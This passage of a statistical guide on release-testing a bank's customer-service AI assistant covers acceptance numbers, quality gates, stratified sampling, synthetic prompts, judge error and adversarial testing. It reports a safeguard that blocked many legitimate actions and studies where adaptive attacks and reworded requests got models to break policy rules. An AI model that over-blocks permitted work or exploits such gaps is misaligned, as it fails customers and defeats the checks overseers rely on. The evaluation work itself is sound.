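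The standard's tables assume a finite lot, so they do not apply directly to a release test of an assistant, which concerns conversations that have not happened yet. If the bank wanted to check a past month of 8,000 refund conversations, it could sample them at random, and 293 clean conversations would be enough instead of 299.

Bernburg and Klauenberg show how much this can matter when a test destroys the items it uses. In one plan from the standard, the inspector tests 50 items from a lot of 90 and accepts the lot if none is defective. The unacceptable defect rate is 2%. If every number of defects was equally likely before the test, an accepted lot has a 44% chance of containing at least one defective item among the remaining 40, which would make their defect rate at least 2.5%. The bank will have so many future conversations that this problem disappears, so the binomial sample sizes are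 the right ones.

The share of released assistants that are over the limit depends on how many bad versions the team submits as well as on the consumer's risk, so a 5% risk does not mean that 5% of them are over the limit. Suppose 90 of 100 versions are bad, with a true violation rate of 1%, and the other ten are good, with a rate of 0.1%. About 4.5 of the bad versions and 7.4 of the good ones pass the zero-failure test, so 38% of the released versions are at the limit. If only ten of the 100 versions were bad, the share would be less than 1%. The test therefore works best as a final check when the team already builds good assistants.

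### Why an observed pass mark is different

IMDA describes a safety threshold as "akin to the passing mark". An exam's pass mark applies to the student's score, with no upper bound calculated for the student's underlying error rate. A test of an assistant can work the same way, but a pass is then much weaker evidence of a low violation rate than it appears to be.

Litmus, the Singapore government's testing service, has a default pass mark of 95%, which allows 80 unsafe responses to 1,600 prompts. If the prompts are independent draws from a larger population of similar ones, 80 failures give a 95% upper bound of 6.0% on the true failure rate. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass 53% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% would require allowing at most 65 failures, which means a pass mark of 95.9%.

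The two rules are fairly close with 1,600 prompts but much further apart in smaller tests. If the bank ran 300 refund cases and required an observed rate of at most 1%, it would allow three violations. An assistant whose true rate of forbidden promises was 1% would pass 65% of the time, and one whose true rate was 2% would pass 15% of the time. Under the other rule, the bank would need 773 cases to allow three violations.

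An agency may deliberately choose an observed pass mark, such as 95% on a standard set of prompts, because it only wants a common, easily understood score. It may know that the true failure rate could be higher than the observed one. But it would be wrong to report a pass as evidence that the chatbot fails less than 5% of the time.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a release rule that takes the uncertainty into account. One of their two industrial cases is a system that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. Its owners required acceptable estimates for at least 70% of images. In a test with 42 images, 35 estimates were acceptable, or 83%. The researchers drew 1,000 new sets of 42 results from the original 42, with repetition, a method known as bootstrapping. From these, they calculated a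 95% confidence interval of 71% to 93%. They then combined the numbers in a capability index:

index = (mean − required rate) / (mean − lower end of interval)

The index was 1.12, and since it was above 1, they concluded that the system could be considered for deployment, with continued monitoring. This rule is equivalent to checking that the lower end of the interval is above the required rate.

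The index overstates the margin by which the system passed. An exact two-sided 95% interval for 35 out of 42 starts at 68.6%, below the required 70%. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound, which suits a pass rule better, is 71.0%. The system therefore passes at 95% confidence but would fail at 97.5%.

Like the plus-or-minus formula, bootstrapping fails on tests with no violations, because every new set drawn from such a test has none. The corresponding index for an upper limit then divides by zero, whether the bank ran three cases or 3,000. For rare violations, the exact acceptance numbers are simpler and safer.

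### Release, hold or reject

A pass-or-fail test treats very different results alike. If it has 473 cases and allows one violation, an assistant with two violations fails just as one with 40 does. It makes sense to separate these results. Two violations leave it unclear whether the true rate is above 1%, so more evidence is needed, but with 40 the rate is clearly above 1% and the assistant needs repairs.

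*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks): pass, fail and inconclusive. Confidence intervals determine the verdict, and a test is inconclusive when it has too few runs to distinguish a real problem from chance. For Clause B, the bank could release the assistant if the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is below 1%, reject it if the 95% lower bound is above 1%, and otherwise put it on hold. With 473 cases, the bank would release the assistant if it had zero or one violation, put it on hold if it had two to nine, and reject it if it had ten or more.

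A wide range of results leads to a hold. An assistant with a violation rate exactly at the limit would be held 93% of the time, and one at twice the limit about half the time. A hold must therefore mean that the assistant stays unreleased until there is better evidence. If managers routinely treated a hold as a mild pass, the test would lose most of its protective value.

Factory inspectors have a precise rule for what to do next. In double sampling, as SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* defines it, the inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few defects and rejects it if there are many. If the number is in between, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the total. The bank could use such a plan for Clause B:

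| Stage | Cases | Release | Take a second sample | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 350 | 0 violations | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| Both samples together | 700 | 2 or fewer | – | 3 or more |

An assistant whose true violation rate is at the limit passes this two-stage plan 4.9% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.1% fails 3.0% of the time, about as often as in the single test with 628 cases and two violations allowed. But the bank needs only about 450 cases on average, because the first sample decides the result in 71% of tests.

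NIST points out that such plans are more complicated, and that nobody knows in advance how much testing a given day will require. The bank would still have to write all 700 cases, so it would save only on running and judging them. It also has to fix the size of the second sample and the rule for it before the first test, because an unplanned retest gives a bad assistant another chance to pass.

Running and judging can be the larger expense for agents. Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in the success rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A check with 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model. A bank assistant that answers questions in a few sentences will cost far less to test per case.

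### Two quality gates from 2026

Software teams often automate the decision with a quality gate, a check that every new version must pass before release. Two recent designs handle uncertainty very differently.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tested a gate with fixed thresholds on an internal marketing assistant. The gate measured five things:

| Measure | Required |
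|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | at least 80% |
| Context kept in research conversations with several turns | at least 90% |
| Response time for 95% of tests | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers with a source, where the task needs one | at least 80% |

A version that meets all five thresholds goes ahead. The gate rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold. If it misses a threshold but no measure falls that low, the gate puts it on hold and the engineers decide. The cutoff for rejection on the safety tests is a 66.5% pass rate, so an assistant that failed 30% of them would only be put on hold.

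Over four weeks and 38 test runs, the gate approved 36 versions, rejected two and put none on hold. Both rejected versions gave a source in only 50% of the answers that needed one. Without the sourcing measure, the gate would have approved both. Removing the safety measure would have changed none of the 38 decisions. The study is good evidence that a single overall score can miss a serious fault. It provides very little evidence about the safety threshold or the hold verdict, since neither affected any of the results.

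The gate compares observed rates with thresholds without allowing for chance. The largest runs had 133 tests, and the assistant passed 97% of the safety tests among them. Even if all 133 had been safety tests, that would mean four failures and an upper bound of almost 7% on the true failure rate, above the 5% that the threshold appears to allow. Keeping the upper bound below 5% would have required no more than two failures.

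The gate's verdicts had little outside confirmation. Two people assessed 60 of the test cases without seeing the verdicts, and one agreed with the gate on 40 and the other on 38. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 16 of the 20 cases the gate marked as failures were too slow, which a reader cannot tell from the text.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, built chance into the decision. Their gate, which an IT consulting firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents, compares a new version with the old one. It starts from the assumption that every pass rate is equally likely, updates a beta distribution for each version with the test results, and calculates the probability that the new version is noticeably worse:

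ρ = P(p_new < p_old − δ)

Here p_new and p_old are the true pass rates, and δ is the smallest decline that matters, three percentage points by default. The gate blocks the new version if ρ is at least 80%. In the stricter of two settings, it sends the version to a person for review if ρ is at least 40% but below 80%, and releases it if ρ is lower. A critical failure, such as leaked personal data, blocks the release regardless of ρ. Missing results can never lead to a release, a sensible precaution that is not in the description of Maiorano's gate.

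The researchers tested the statistical part on simulated results and compared it with a simple gate that releases any version whose observed pass rate is at most three points lower than the old one. With 200 test cases per version, the two gates released the following shares of new versions:

| True change in the pass rate | Simple gate | AGO gate, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% |
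| No change | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% |

With the stricter setting, the gate released fewer worsened versions at every test size from 20 to 200 cases, but still released 22% to 35% of them. With the looser setting, which requires review only when ρ reaches 50%, it sometimes did no better than the simple gate.

The main reason is that each version is tested on only 200 cases, so the difference between two observed pass rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. A true decline of five points therefore often looks like a decline of less than three. The beta-binomial model measures this uncertainty but cannot remove it. The threshold is also lenient, since the gate can release a version that has a 39% probability of being noticeably worse.

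Comparing each new version with the old one also suits the bank's purpose poorly, because a series of small declines can take the assistant past its limit. The bank could use the same model with a fixed limit instead. If every rate is assumed equally likely before testing, one violation in 473 cases gives a 4.9% probability that the true rate exceeds 1%. If the bank released a version only when this probability was at most 5%, its decisions would be almost the same as with the acceptance numbers. The number of cases and the chosen threshold affect a gate's strictness much more than the choice between the two kinds of statistics.

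### Forty clauses at once

The bank's policy has three clauses, but a real policy can easily have 40. Suppose each clause has a 1% limit and its own zero-failure test with 299 cases. Forty tests give many more chances for error than one, and whether the bank has to correct for this depends on what it wants to claim.

If the organisation releases the assistant only when all 40 clauses pass, it doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests. An assistant that is over the limit on one clause passes that clause's test at most 5% of the time, and also having to pass the other 39 tests cannot make release more likely. If the assistant is over the limit on several clauses, the probability of a wrong release is the same or lower. This holds even if violations of different clauses tend to occur together.

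If the bank instead publishes a report that certifies each clause separately, every entry is a claim that can be wrong. In the worst case, the assistant is just over the limit on all 40 clauses. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one clause passes wrongly is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. A reader who relies on the entry for one particular clause is still protected, because that clause has at most a 5% chance of passing if the assistant is over the limit. But this protection doesn't extend to a reader who picks out the clauses that passed and assumes that all of those entries are correct.

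The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted error among the clauses. With 40 clauses, each test may have a false-pass risk of only 5% / 40 = 0.125%:

n ≥ ln 0.00125 / ln 0.99 = 665.1

Each clause then needs 666 clean cases instead of 299, and the whole policy needs 26,640 instead of 11,960. The probability of any false pass in the report is at most 5%, again whether or not the clauses are related. Cutting the risk per clause to a fortieth only slightly more than doubles the size of the test.

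An alternative that requires less testing is to keep the 299 cases and report that, with a 5% risk per clause, the expected number of false passes among the 40 clauses is at most two. A compliance department may find that acceptable for an internal overview used to decide which clauses need more work. It would be a poor basis for telling customers that the assistant complies with every clause.

Good assistants have the opposite problem. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% on every clause passes each zero-failure test 74% of the time. With three clauses, it would pass all the tests 41% of the time. With 40, if the results are independent, the probability is about six in a million. The release rule that needed no correction against false passes would therefore block practically every release, and the Bonferroni sizes would make this even worse. Allowing violations helps a great deal:

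| Plan for each clause | Cases for 40 clauses | Chance that an assistant at 0.1% on every clause passes all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 299 cases, 0 allowed | 11,960 | 0.0006% |
| 473 cases, 1 allowed | 18,920 | 3% |
| 628 cases, 2 allowed | 25,120 | 35% |
| 773 cases, 3 allowed | 30,920 | 72% |
| 1,049 cases, 5 allowed | 41,960 | 97% |

The bank had little reason to allow more than one or two violations of a single clause if the assistant was this good. But with 40 clauses, even a 0.8% risk of wrongly failing each clause blocks more than a quarter of releases, so the bank has to choose the acceptance number for the policy as a whole.

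Each check in these totals covers one clause in one conversation, but the same conversation can be used to check several clauses. A conversation about a disputed fee, for example, may test the rules on refunds, complaints, tone and personal data. If each test conversation is relevant to four clauses on average, 30,920 checks take about 7,730 conversations. Sharing conversations makes the results for different clauses depend on one another, but the 5% limit on wrong releases does not require independent results. The judge still has to check each clause separately, and each clause still needs its full number of relevant conversations.

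## Which conversations the test set represents

The pass rules so far assume that the bank draws its test cases at random from the conversations to which a clause applies. This is hard for Clause C, which applies to only 0.5% of conversations. The bank would need to draw about 599,000 conversations at random (2,995 / 0.005) to collect 2,995 relevant cases. It therefore has to select or write cases, and the upper bound then applies only to the kinds of conversation it selected or wrote.

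Kaur gives the example of an assistant that fails only in one kind of conversation, which is almost absent from the test but very common in use. The assistant will probably pass the test and then fail most of its customers. A test that finds no violations therefore puts no limit on the violation rate in use unless there is some reason to believe that the test cases resemble real conversations. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble real attacks.

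### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list from which the bank draws its cases, and it rarely exactly matches the population the bank cares about. For example, logs from January to March contain few questions about summer travel, and logs from before the launch of a new credit card contain none about its fees.

Suppose the bank finds refund conversations by searching its logs for the word "refund". The search finds 7,000 of the 8,000 relevant conversations a month and misses 1,000 in which customers wrote something like "I want my money back". If 299 random cases from the 7,000 contain no violations, the upper bound of 1% applies only to those 7,000. The test did not sample the other 1,000, so in the worst case the overall rate could be 0.875 × 1% + 0.125 × 100% = 13.4%. The true rate is probably much lower, but the bank can check by reading a random sample of the conversations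 the search did not return. About 1.1% of these are refund conversations, so a sample of 300 should contain around three.

Old conversations are also of limited use as test cases. The bank can send a customer's first message to a new version of the assistant, but the customer's later messages responded to what the old version wrote. Once the new version answers differently, a person or another model has to play the customer.

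### Strata and reweighting

The mix of cases a tester chooses also affects the result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the supplier has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% on average, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

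The bank can do the same for Clause B. It divides refund conversations into groups, called strata, draws cases at random within each, and weights each observed rate by that stratum's share of real traffic:

estimated rate = Σ Wₕ · pₕ

Wₕ is the share of stratum h in real traffic, and pₕ is its observed violation rate. Suppose the bank suspects that complicated requests cause most violations, so it oversamples them, making their share of the test set far larger than their share of real traffic.

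| Refund conversation about | Share of traffic | Test cases | Violations | Observed rate | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one recent fee | 80% | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| a fee the customer has disputed before | 16% | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| several fees or accounts | 4% | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 0.16% |
| all | 100% | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.52% |

The weighted estimate is 0.52%. The unweighted rate of 1.6% is well over the limit, but it describes a mix of conversations that the assistant never encounters. If traffic changes, the bank can update the weighted estimate without running another test. For example, if requests about several fees or accounts grew to 12% of traffic and those about one recent fee fell to 72%, the estimate would rise to 0.82%.

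The estimate is below the limit, but the bank still needs an upper bound. A cautious method is to calculate an exact bound for each stratum, dividing the 5% error among the three, and then weight the bounds. This gives an overall bound of about 2.0%, of which 1.2 points come from the first stratum, where 400 cases are too few for such a large share of traffic. A plain random sample of 1,000 cases with five violations would have had an upper bound of about 1.05%. Oversampling taught the bank much more about the difficult conversations but weakened the bound on the overall rate. If the overall limit decides the release, most cases should come from the largest stratum.

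Oversampling greatly reduces the number of test cases needed when violations can occur only in a small part of the traffic. Suppose the assistant can access another customer's records in only 10% of the conversations relevant to Clause C, such as those about joint accounts. An overall limit of 0.1% then corresponds to 1% within that group, so 299 clean cases from it are enough, instead of 2,995. This holds only if disclosures are impossible in the other 90%, an assumption that access controls could justify but that shouldn't rest on a tester's hunch.

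Sampling can also favour individual cases that look risky. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on models that write code, covers designs that group cases by risk score and then draw at random within each group. Importance sampling, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) defines it, gives each result a weight equal to its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. In the bank's example, a violation in the first stratum has a weight of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and one in the third has a weight of 0.04 / 0.3 = 0.13.

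Large weights make the estimate unstable. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases came from the first stratum, each would have a weight of 40, and a single violation would add four percentage points to the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by mixing in cases drawn from the ordinary distribution. If a fifth of the cases are ordinary draws, no weight can exceed five. The method also requires that every kind of conversation in which a violation could occur has some chance of being selected, because weighting cannot correct for cases the bank never draws.

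### What synthetic prompts can represent

The bank can write test cases itself or have a language model generate them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that combines three sources. Real prompts, left almost unedited, preserve users' messy wording and unclear intentions. Experts write prompts for situations that are rare in real queries. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and provide matched versions for controlled comparisons, such as the same request from a customer and from a customer's spouse.

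Synthetic prompts are good at covering a written policy, because a generator can produce cases for every clause and exception, but they are much worse at reproducing how often each situation occurs. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions with authentic ones for a system that looks up documents before it answers. The generated questions were spread across the whole collection, while the authentic ones were short and concentrated on a few pages. A trivial system that always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the authentic questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. The generator was also designed to produce only questions that the documents could answer, whereas nearly half of the authentic ones needed live data or a refusal.

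The bias can make a system look worse as well as better. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a production system in which over 90% of synthetic queries needed extra help from a language model to find the right article, compared with 27.8% of real queries. Real users typed about seven words, often keywords from the article, whereas the synthetic queries used 10 to 20 words and a broader vocabulary.

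Both studies measured how well a system finds documents, so they are only indirect evidence about policy violations, but the same problem could easily affect Clause B. A generated customer may ask politely for "a refund of the overdraft fee as a gesture of goodwill", while a real one may write "35 euros?? again??" and expect the assistant to work out the rest. The bank should at least compare its synthetic cases with a few hundred real ones on length, number of turns and topic, and weight the synthetic cases to match the share of each kind of request in its logs. The test set will still omit any kind of request that nobody thought of, because weighting only changes the proportions of the kinds already included.

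Synthetic data has a clear advantage for Clause C because the bank can fill a test system with invented customers, so a disclosure during the test doesn't harm anyone. The invented records need the same complications as real ones, such as former spouses who still share an address.

### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

Some users deliberately try to make an assistant break its rules. In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes, using 1,100 rules from invented company policies. They first asked six models directly for something the policy prohibited. In a second test, they asked permitted questions before making the prohibited request. In a third, another model planned an attack and adapted it to the tested model's replies.

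| Model | Adaptive attack | One direct request | Permitted questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 25.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 37.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 38.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| qwen3-32b | 74.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 76.8% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between the tests matters more than the rates themselves. Longer conversations alone do not explain the gap, since five of the six models did no worse when permitted questions came first. Part of it arises because a rule counted as broken in the third test if any of five attack strategies succeeded, each with up to seven turns. If the strategies had succeeded independently, gpt-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per strategy, which is still 28 times its rate on direct requests.

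A violation rate pooled across ordinary and adversarial prompts has no useful meaning, because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose an assistant breaks Clause B in 0.3% of ordinary refund conversations and 30% of adversarial ones. A test with 900 ordinary and 100 adversarial cases will show a rate of about 3.3%, and one with 500 of each will show about 15%. Weighting by real traffic doesn't solve this, because the share of attacks is hard to measure and can rise suddenly when someone posts a successful trick online. The calibrated frequency discussed earlier has the same weakness. *Best Practice*, guidance on automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises that tests of a customer-facing application approximate real use. It leaves adversarial testing outside its scope as a different kind of test.

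The two rates also need separate limits because the harm differs. A false refund promise misleads an ordinary customer, but not someone who spent an hour extracting it. The bank might therefore tolerate a much higher rate of Clause B violations under attack. A Clause C violation harms another customer who had no part in the conversation, so the hard gate has to apply to attacks as well.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt to obtain another customer's data has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A limit for attacks should therefore specify the effort as well as the rate, for example that at most 5% of attackers succeed within two hours. Each trial is then a whole attack, and Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one. Fifty-nine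 unsuccessful attacks, each started afresh, would give an upper bound of 5% on the success rate, at 95% confidence, for attackers of similar skill and persistence.

Reporting ordinary and adversarial results separately also shows how a safeguard affects ordinary customers. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two safeguards, Policy-Guard and Tool-Guard, that can block the actions of AI assistants with access to tools. Policy-Guard reduced failures under attack by an average of 9.4%, slightly more than Tool-Guard's 8.6%. But it also blocked 18% to 38% of the legitimate actions that would have changed data, compared with at most 6% for Tool-Guard. Policy-Guard also lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks for all six assistants. A bank that looked only at the adversarial results would have chosen Policy-Guard, which its customers would like less.

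### Conversations that involve several clauses

Testing one clause at a time can miss violations that occur only when several clauses restrict the same answer. For example, a customer with a joint account might ask for a fee back and also ask whether their former partner has received a refund. The assistant has to answer the fee request according to the tariff without revealing whether the former partner received a refund.

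Liu and colleagues built a testing framework called COPAL for such requests. It first looks for clauses that could apply to the same plausible request but affect the answer in different ways. For example, one clause might permit part of an answer while another forbids the rest, or one might require an identity check before the assistant gives information that another allows. A model then writes the request and lists what the response must include and avoid. Nine models answered 900 of these requests for 30 invented companies and made errors in 33.1% of their responses.

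The researchers used the single-clause comparison described earlier to test whether combining clauses caused the errors. On average, the five models in that comparison made errors in 3.0% of the single-clause requests and 31.1% of the combined ones. Length made little difference, with error rates of 29.3% in the shortest quarter of the combined requests and 30.7% in the longest. When a request involved several clauses that did not affect one another, the error rate was only 1.3%.

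COPAL deliberately looks for difficult requests, so the 33.1% does not estimate the error rate in ordinary traffic. Two models had an error rate of 4.0% on requests that the request-writing model produced from the policy text alone, compared with 31.9% on COPAL's requests. An error could also be a refusal to provide permitted information, which would not break a clause like B. The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. In the 1,000 real exchanges from one company, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these accounted for 79% of the errors.

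The bank's assistant can therefore pass the test for a clause and still exceed that clause's limit in use. Suppose half of all refund conversations also involve another clause that restricts the answer. The assistant breaks Clause B in 0.3% of the conversations that involve only Clause B and 2.4% of those that involve both clauses, for an overall rate of 1.35%. If every test case involved only Clause B, this assistant would pass the 1,312-case test about 95% of the time.

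The bank can keep its clause-by-clause limits if each clause's test cases include combinations of clauses in the proportions found in real traffic. The combinations then form another stratum. The bank may also want a limit for the conversation as a whole, because small rates add up across clauses. If a conversation involves four clauses, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 3.9%.

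### Similar prompts and the effective sample size

A test set with the right mix of conversations can still have too few independent cases. Suppose the bank needs 2,995 cases for Clause C, so it writes 100 templates and has a language model paraphrase each one 30 times. This produces 3,000 prompts, but paraphrases of the same template are not independent, so the effective sample size is much smaller.

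The usual correction is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview people in groups, such as several members of one household. For groups of m similar prompts,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

effective sample size = number of prompts / design effect

Here r is the correlation between results within a group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines r as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if the results for paraphrases of one template are no more alike than the results for any other prompts, and 1 if paraphrases of one template always have the same result. When groups differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

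With r = 0.3, the design effect for the bank's prompts is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, and the effective sample size is 3,000 / 9.7 ≈ 309. A test with no violations therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate, which is ten times the limit for Clause C.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
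| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 309 | 0.96% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

Correlations of this size do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ran each prompt about 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. The effect varies widely between tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on reading tests with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one test but increased it by only 10% on another.

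More paraphrases would hardly help the bank. With 300 per template instead of 30, it would have 30,000 prompts, but the effective sample size would rise only from 309 to 331, and no number of paraphrases could raise it above 100 / 0.3 = 333. To reach an effective sample size of 2,995 with 30 paraphrases per template, the bank would need about 970 templates.

Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own violation rate drawn from a beta distribution. For the bank's 3,000 prompts and r = 0.3, that model gives an upper bound of 0.45%, about half the approximate figure. But the bound depends on how violation rates vary across templates. If about 3% of all possible templates are weak, and the assistant breaks the clause in 31% of the paraphrases of those templates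 and never in paraphrases of the rest, the correlation is again 0.3 but the overall violation rate is 0.9%. A random set of 100 templates would contain no weak ones about 5% of the time, and adding paraphrases would then not reveal the problem. The bank can't tell which pattern it has, so it should use the approximation's bound of about 1% for its pass rule. Under either pattern, the test doesn't show that the violation rate is within the 0.1% limit.

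### Why a clean test cannot reveal the correlation

To estimate r, the bank has to see whether violations cluster in particular templates. A clean test has no violations, so the variance is zero both between and within templates, and the formula for r becomes zero divided by zero. The 3,000 clean results are therefore compatible with every row of the table above.

The bank has to get r from somewhere else, such as an earlier version that failed more often on the same templates. It can use the equation

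r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the overall violation rate and q is the rate among other paraphrases of a template after one has produced a violation. If the old version broke the clause in 2% of cases, but in 32% of cases after one such violation, r is 0.30 / 0.98 = 0.31. The new version may differ, especially if the developers fixed exactly those templates. If the bank has no earlier failures, the safe choice is r = 1, which counts each template once. It should choose the value before the test, since a team that sees a clean result will be tempted by a low one.

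### Repeated runs or new prompts

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the bank could also run each prompt several times. Miller separates the two sources of chance variation in an average score:

variance = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

In this formula, n is the number of prompts, K is the number of runs of each prompt, V_between is the variance between prompts, and V_within is the average variance between runs of one prompt. More runs of each prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. In Miller's example, where every level of difficulty is equally common, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

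In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made four variants of each of 370 harmful requests, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. Across five models, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one variant. The researchers found no new unsafe responses when they ran the original wording five times on two of the models at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

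The researchers conclude that testing a single wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. That is right if the test is meant to measure whether any of several wordings gets through, which is what matters to an attacker. It is less clear for an average violation rate, because rewording changed which requests failed much more than how many failed. GPT-4o, for example, gave unsafe responses to 5.4% of the original requests and to between 4.3% and 7.0% of each kind of variant. The study also confirms that results for variants of the same request are correlated. If five attempts at each request had failed independently at the observed rates, 26% to 58% of requests would have produced at least one unsafe response, but the actual range was 12% to 28%.

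Repeated runs reveal more at the temperature customers encounter. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that models often switch between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt when the temperature or random seed changes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that, for several models, most prompts appeared free of failures when run only once or a few times. If the assistant breaks Clause B in 10% of its answers to a common question about overdraft fees, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 20 runs will miss it only 12% of the time. Repeated runs are worth doing for questions that thousands of customers ask. The bank should do them at the assistant's normal temperature, since Miller warns that lowering it can change the average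 score as well as the variation.

The bank also has to report whether it measured the violation rate per prompt or per response. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate is 1.2% per prompt but could be from 0.24% to 1.2% per response, which is the rate customers experience.

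The best number of variants or runs depends on cost. If writing a new template costs C and running and judging one prompt costs c, the standard survey formula for the most efficient group size is

m = √( (C / c) · (1 − r) / r )

If a new template costs 20 times as much as a run and r is 0.3, this gives about seven paraphrases per template. The bank's 100 templates with 30 paraphrases each cost as much as 5,000 runs. For the same money, it could have had 185 templates with seven paraphrases each, which would have raised the effective sample size from 309 to about 460.

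### A fixed benchmark or the wider population

Repeated runs are more useful if the bank only wants to know how the assistant does on one fixed set of prompts. NIST calls accuracy on a fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population discussed earlier "generalized accuracy". NIST AI 800-3 compares ways of estimating both, using results from 22 models on three sets of questions covering graduate-level science, reasoning tasks and general knowledge in several languages.

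NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, illustrates the difference with the science questions. The usual method takes the average score and calculates its standard error from the variation between questions. The resulting interval is wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. It is valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question more often can narrow it somewhat. A bank that wants to know whether a new version does better on its standard 200 refund cases needs to measure benchmark accuracy, but the limit for Clause B concerns generalized accuracy.

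NIST also tested a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

This method produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the questions. It also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The bank should therefore base its strata on past violations where it can, because the refund requests that staff consider difficult may not be the ones the assistant gets wrong.

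The bank could use such a model for Clause A, where a 5% limit allows enough violations to estimate which prompts are difficult. It would help little with Clause C. If no prompt has produced a disclosure, the data cannot show that one prompt is riskier than another, and any difference in the estimates comes from the model's assumptions.

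## How errors by the judge change the numbers

The sample sizes and pass rules so far assume that the judge is always right. In practice, a judge misses some violations and flags some responses that comply. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of compliant responses that it clears. The rate at which it flags responses is therefore a mixture of correct flags and false ones:

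f = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

Suppose the judge for Clause B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. If the true violation rate p is 1%, meaning the assistant makes forbidden refund promises in 1% of refund conversations, the flagged rate f is 0.8 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.79%, and more than half of those flags are false. If the assistant never makes a forbidden promise, the judge still flags 1% of conversations, so a bank that compared the flagged rate directly with its 1% limit would often fail that assistant.

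When violations are common, missed violations outnumber false flags, so the flagged rate is lower than the true rate. For this judge, the two errors cancel at a true rate of about 4.8%. The flagged rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

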